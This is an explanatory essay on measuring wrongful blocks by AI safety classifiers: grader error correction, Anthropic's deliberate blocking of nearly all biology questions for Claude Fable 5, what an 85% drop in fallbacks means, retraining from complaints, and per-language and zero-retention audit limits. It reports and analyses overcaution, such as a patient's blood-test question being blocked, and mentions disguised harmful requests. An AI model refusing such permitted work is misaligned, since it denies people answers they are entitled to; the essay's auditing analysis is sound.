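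AI graders can have error rates close to those in the example above. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether points from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. The model correctly matched 61 of 70 similar pairs (87%) and wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar ones (3.2%). With only 94 dissimilar pairs, the true rate of wrong matches could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%. As the table shows, a developer with a range that wide could not tell whether 7% of its blocks were wrongful or almost none.

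The correction also fails when graders are weak. If they catch 60% of wrongful blocks and mislabel 40% of rightful ones as wrongful, the formula divides by 0.2 and magnifies every sampling error fivefold. If a grader reports no wrongful blocks, the formula has nothing to scale up. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI graders that missed most of the faults in customer transactions, concludes that without independent human labels, a reported error rate of zero puts no upper limit on the true rate.

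This method depends on the experts who supply the known answers. If they misunderstand pathogens in the same way as the classifier, the formula will reproduce their mistake. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) warn in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that a confidence interval covers only sampling error. They also warn that a blind spot shared by the safeguard, the appeal reviewers and the auditors makes the safeguard look better and reduces successful appeals. Using more varied graders and deliberately difficult test cases reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

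Appeals can partly check the audit. Suppose an audit implies that at most 200 of the 8,000 endings were wrongful, but reviewers have already reversed 260 on appeal. Agarwal and colleagues show that if both measurements are sound, such a contradiction should be rare however bad the safeguard is, so it suggests a fault in the measurements. The graders may be too lenient towards the safeguard, or the company may have restored some users out of goodwill. To find out, the company could have graders judge a sample of the successful appeals again without telling them that the appeals succeeded.

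### Deliberate blocks of harmless requests

Some disputes remain even when graders understand a request perfectly. For example, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it deliberately blocked the model from answering almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker *fallback* model. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

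Harmful and harmless biology can look alike. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom. But the block also included very likely benign requests as a safety margin, such as the patient's request to interpret a blood test.

One can reasonably argue that blocking the patient's request was not an error. Suppose a developer considers one miss 100,000 times as bad as one wrongful block. If it cannot tell which requests in a group are dangerous, it should block the whole group when more than about one in 100,000 of them is. Blocking may then be correct even though nearly everyone blocked is harmless.

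However, a developer that excluded deliberate blocks from its error count could reduce the count to zero by forbidding everything. The patient is denied the same answer whether the classifier misread the question or followed a broad instruction. Anthropic uses the term "false positives" for low-risk requests that its safety margin catches. The clearest approach is to count deliberate blocks of low-risk requests as wrongful under the Usage Policy and report them separately from the classifier's mistakes. Engineers can fix the mistakes by improving the classifier, but the patient will get an answer only if the rule changes, which may require a more precise classifier.

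### What the 85% figure measures

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that biology-related fallbacks had fallen by 85%. That figure is the change in the number of blocks, not a false positive rate, which would require the number of permitted requests and the share of them that the classifier still blocks.

Suppose people send 10,000 biology requests, 9,000 harmless and 1,000 forbidden, and the original classifier blocks them all. An 85% reduction leaves 1,500 blocks, which could include all of the forbidden requests or none of them.

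| | At launch | Precise update | Careless update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests blocked | 9,000 | 500 | 1,200 |
| Forbidden requests blocked | 1,000 | 1,000 | 300 |
| Total blocks | 10,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| False positive rate | 100% | 5.6% | 13.3% |
| Wrongful-block share | 90% | 33% | 80% |
| Misses | 0 | 0 | 700 |

Anthropic states that the new classifier still generally reacts to harmful and dual-use requests. This is evidence against the careless version, but the statement does not give the number of requests the classifier misses.

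Anthropic's later *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the figure differently, saying that the biology safeguards "fire 85% less often for benign requests" about elementary biology and medicine. That is a relative fall in the false positive rate for one group of requests, whereas the figure in the August announcement covered all biology fallbacks. Anthropic has not published the false positive rate, but if the first classifier blocked nearly all of these benign requests, the new one would still block about 15% of them.

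The same announcement says that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives. Part of the drop comes from a new rule that allows using the model to find software vulnerabilities. A request to find one may have been correctly blocked under the old rules but be permitted under the new ones. To tell how much of the drop comes from better classification rather than looser rules, an auditor would have to grade the old and new classifiers' decisions on the same requests under both sets of rules.

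### From complaint to retrained classifier

Anthropic discovered without needing complaints that Fable 5 was blocking harmless biology questions, but complaints could still show which harmless uses people cared about. The company then revised the classifier's written rules (its *constitution*) with experts' advice, retrained the classifier on data based on those rules, and only then rechecked it on harmful requests.

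This order offers some protection against adversarial users, because the training labels come from the rules instead of the complaints. A thousand people complaining about refused weapons requests can draw attention to the topic, but they can't get those requests labeled harmless unless they also persuade whoever writes the rules. Anthropic has not explained how it chose which uses to permit, so this protection may be weaker than it looks.

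A developer that follows this route should use complaints to find cases to review, not to label them. If it trained a classifier to treat all 1,560 complaints in the first row of the complaint table as wrongful blocks, 97% of the labels would be wrong. It could instead notice that many complaints concern blood tests, draw a random sample of blocked requests about blood tests, and have blind graders judge them. The sample would include requests from people who never complained. The developer would have to keep this sample separate from the main audit, because blocked requests on a topic chosen from complaints do not represent all blocks.

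The developer also needs to finish measuring with audit data before training on them. Suppose an audit finds 20 wrongful endings among 400, and engineers train the classifier on those 20. If it memorises them and learns nothing else, a second audit of the same 400 conversations will find no errors, although 380 similar mistakes remain among the original 8,000 endings. Agarwal and colleagues warn that tuning a system on a known audit set inflates its measured quality. Engineers can still train the classifier on the 20 cases if the next audit uses a new random sample.

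Before releasing a looser classifier, the developer should test whether it lets forbidden requests through. The developer can run the old and new versions on the same requests and grade a sample of those that only the old version blocked. Each update in the table newly allows 8,500 requests. A random sample of 300 would contain about 25 forbidden requests after the careless update and none after the precise one. If graders found none, up to about 1% of the newly allowed requests could still be forbidden, by the rule of three. That might be acceptable for rude language but not for help with pathogens, so the most dangerous subjects also need tests written by experts, including attempts to disguise a harmful request.

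### Error rates by user group

A safeguard can work badly for a particular group without this showing in its overall error rate. The Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to report accuracy figures for each of the EU's 24 official languages. Auditing 400 blocks in each language would take 9,600 reviews. Agarwal and colleagues point out that people who appeal less get less protection from any check based on appeals, which is another reason to sample each group directly.

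Graders may be less accurate for some groups than for others. Suppose 5% of blocks are wrongful for both English and Russian prompts, and graders catch 90% of these in each language. They mislabel 3% of the rightful blocks as wrongful in English, but 8% in Russian because they miss some threats and insults. They would call 7.35% of the English blocks wrongful and 12.1% of the Russian ones. If the developer corrected both figures with the English error rates, it would conclude that wrongful blocks were about twice as common in Russian (10.5% against 5%), although only the graders' accuracy differed.

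Errors in the other direction can hide a real difference. If 15% of blocks on a dialect were wrongful but graders caught only 40% of them, the same correction would give a rate of 6.4%. Edwards and colleagues therefore recommend separate error rates for each group when measurement accuracy differs between them.

Such differences can be large. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested a language model that judged whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. The model misjudged 2.3% of items for the film site MovieLens, 7.5% for the review site Yelp and 21.8% for Amazon. The researchers tried the Rogan–Gladen correction separately for each catalogue, but MovieLens had only three human-labelled examples of missing items, and three of its four corrected rates fell below zero. A developer that audits a small language group can easily have too few labelled examples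 as well.

### Conversations that auditors cannot read

Graders need to read blocked conversations, and some customers do not allow this. Under *zero data retention*, a provider does not store a customer's prompts or the model's answers after processing them. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a minimum retention period of 30 days for the company's most capable models, including Fable 5.2, but temporarily allows zero retention for eligible business customers. The safety classifiers still run on these customers' traffic, so they can block requests that Anthropic's graders can never read.

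Auditors can learn little about these customers from the remaining traffic. Suppose 2,000 of 8,000 blocks fall under zero retention, and an audit finds that 5% of the other 6,000 were wrongful. The wrongful share of all 8,000 could then be from 3.75% to 28.75%. The unreadable blocks may also differ from the audited ones, since customers who want this privacy include law firms, banks and companies that handle drug-safety reports.

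Anthropic plans to replace the temporary arrangement with a system that lets customers keep the data in their own cloud storage. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says automated monitoring will send warnings directly to the customer's staff, so Anthropic employees won't need to review them. It also says human reviewers are still useful for confirming misuse and clearing false positives.

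The customer's staff could also grade a random sample of blocks and send Anthropic only the totals. They would have an interest in the result because their company wants fewer blocks. Anthropic could measure their bias by including test cases with known answers, then adjust the totals with the Rogan–Gladen correction. Asking blocked users for permission to read their conversations would be simpler, but it would bring back selection bias.

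Privacy limits can also remove context that a grader needs. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, on how a cyberattack may be visible only across several conversations. Someone might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one chat and about remote access in another. A grader who can read only the second chat might judge a justified block wrongful.

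Deletion after 30 days leaves enough time for a monthly audit, but not for some later checks. If Anthropic changed its biology rules in the autumn, it could not regrade most of the summer's blocks under the new rules. It could keep the graders' verdicts and a description of each case that leaves out the user's words, but a new grader would have to rely on the first grader's reading of the conversation.
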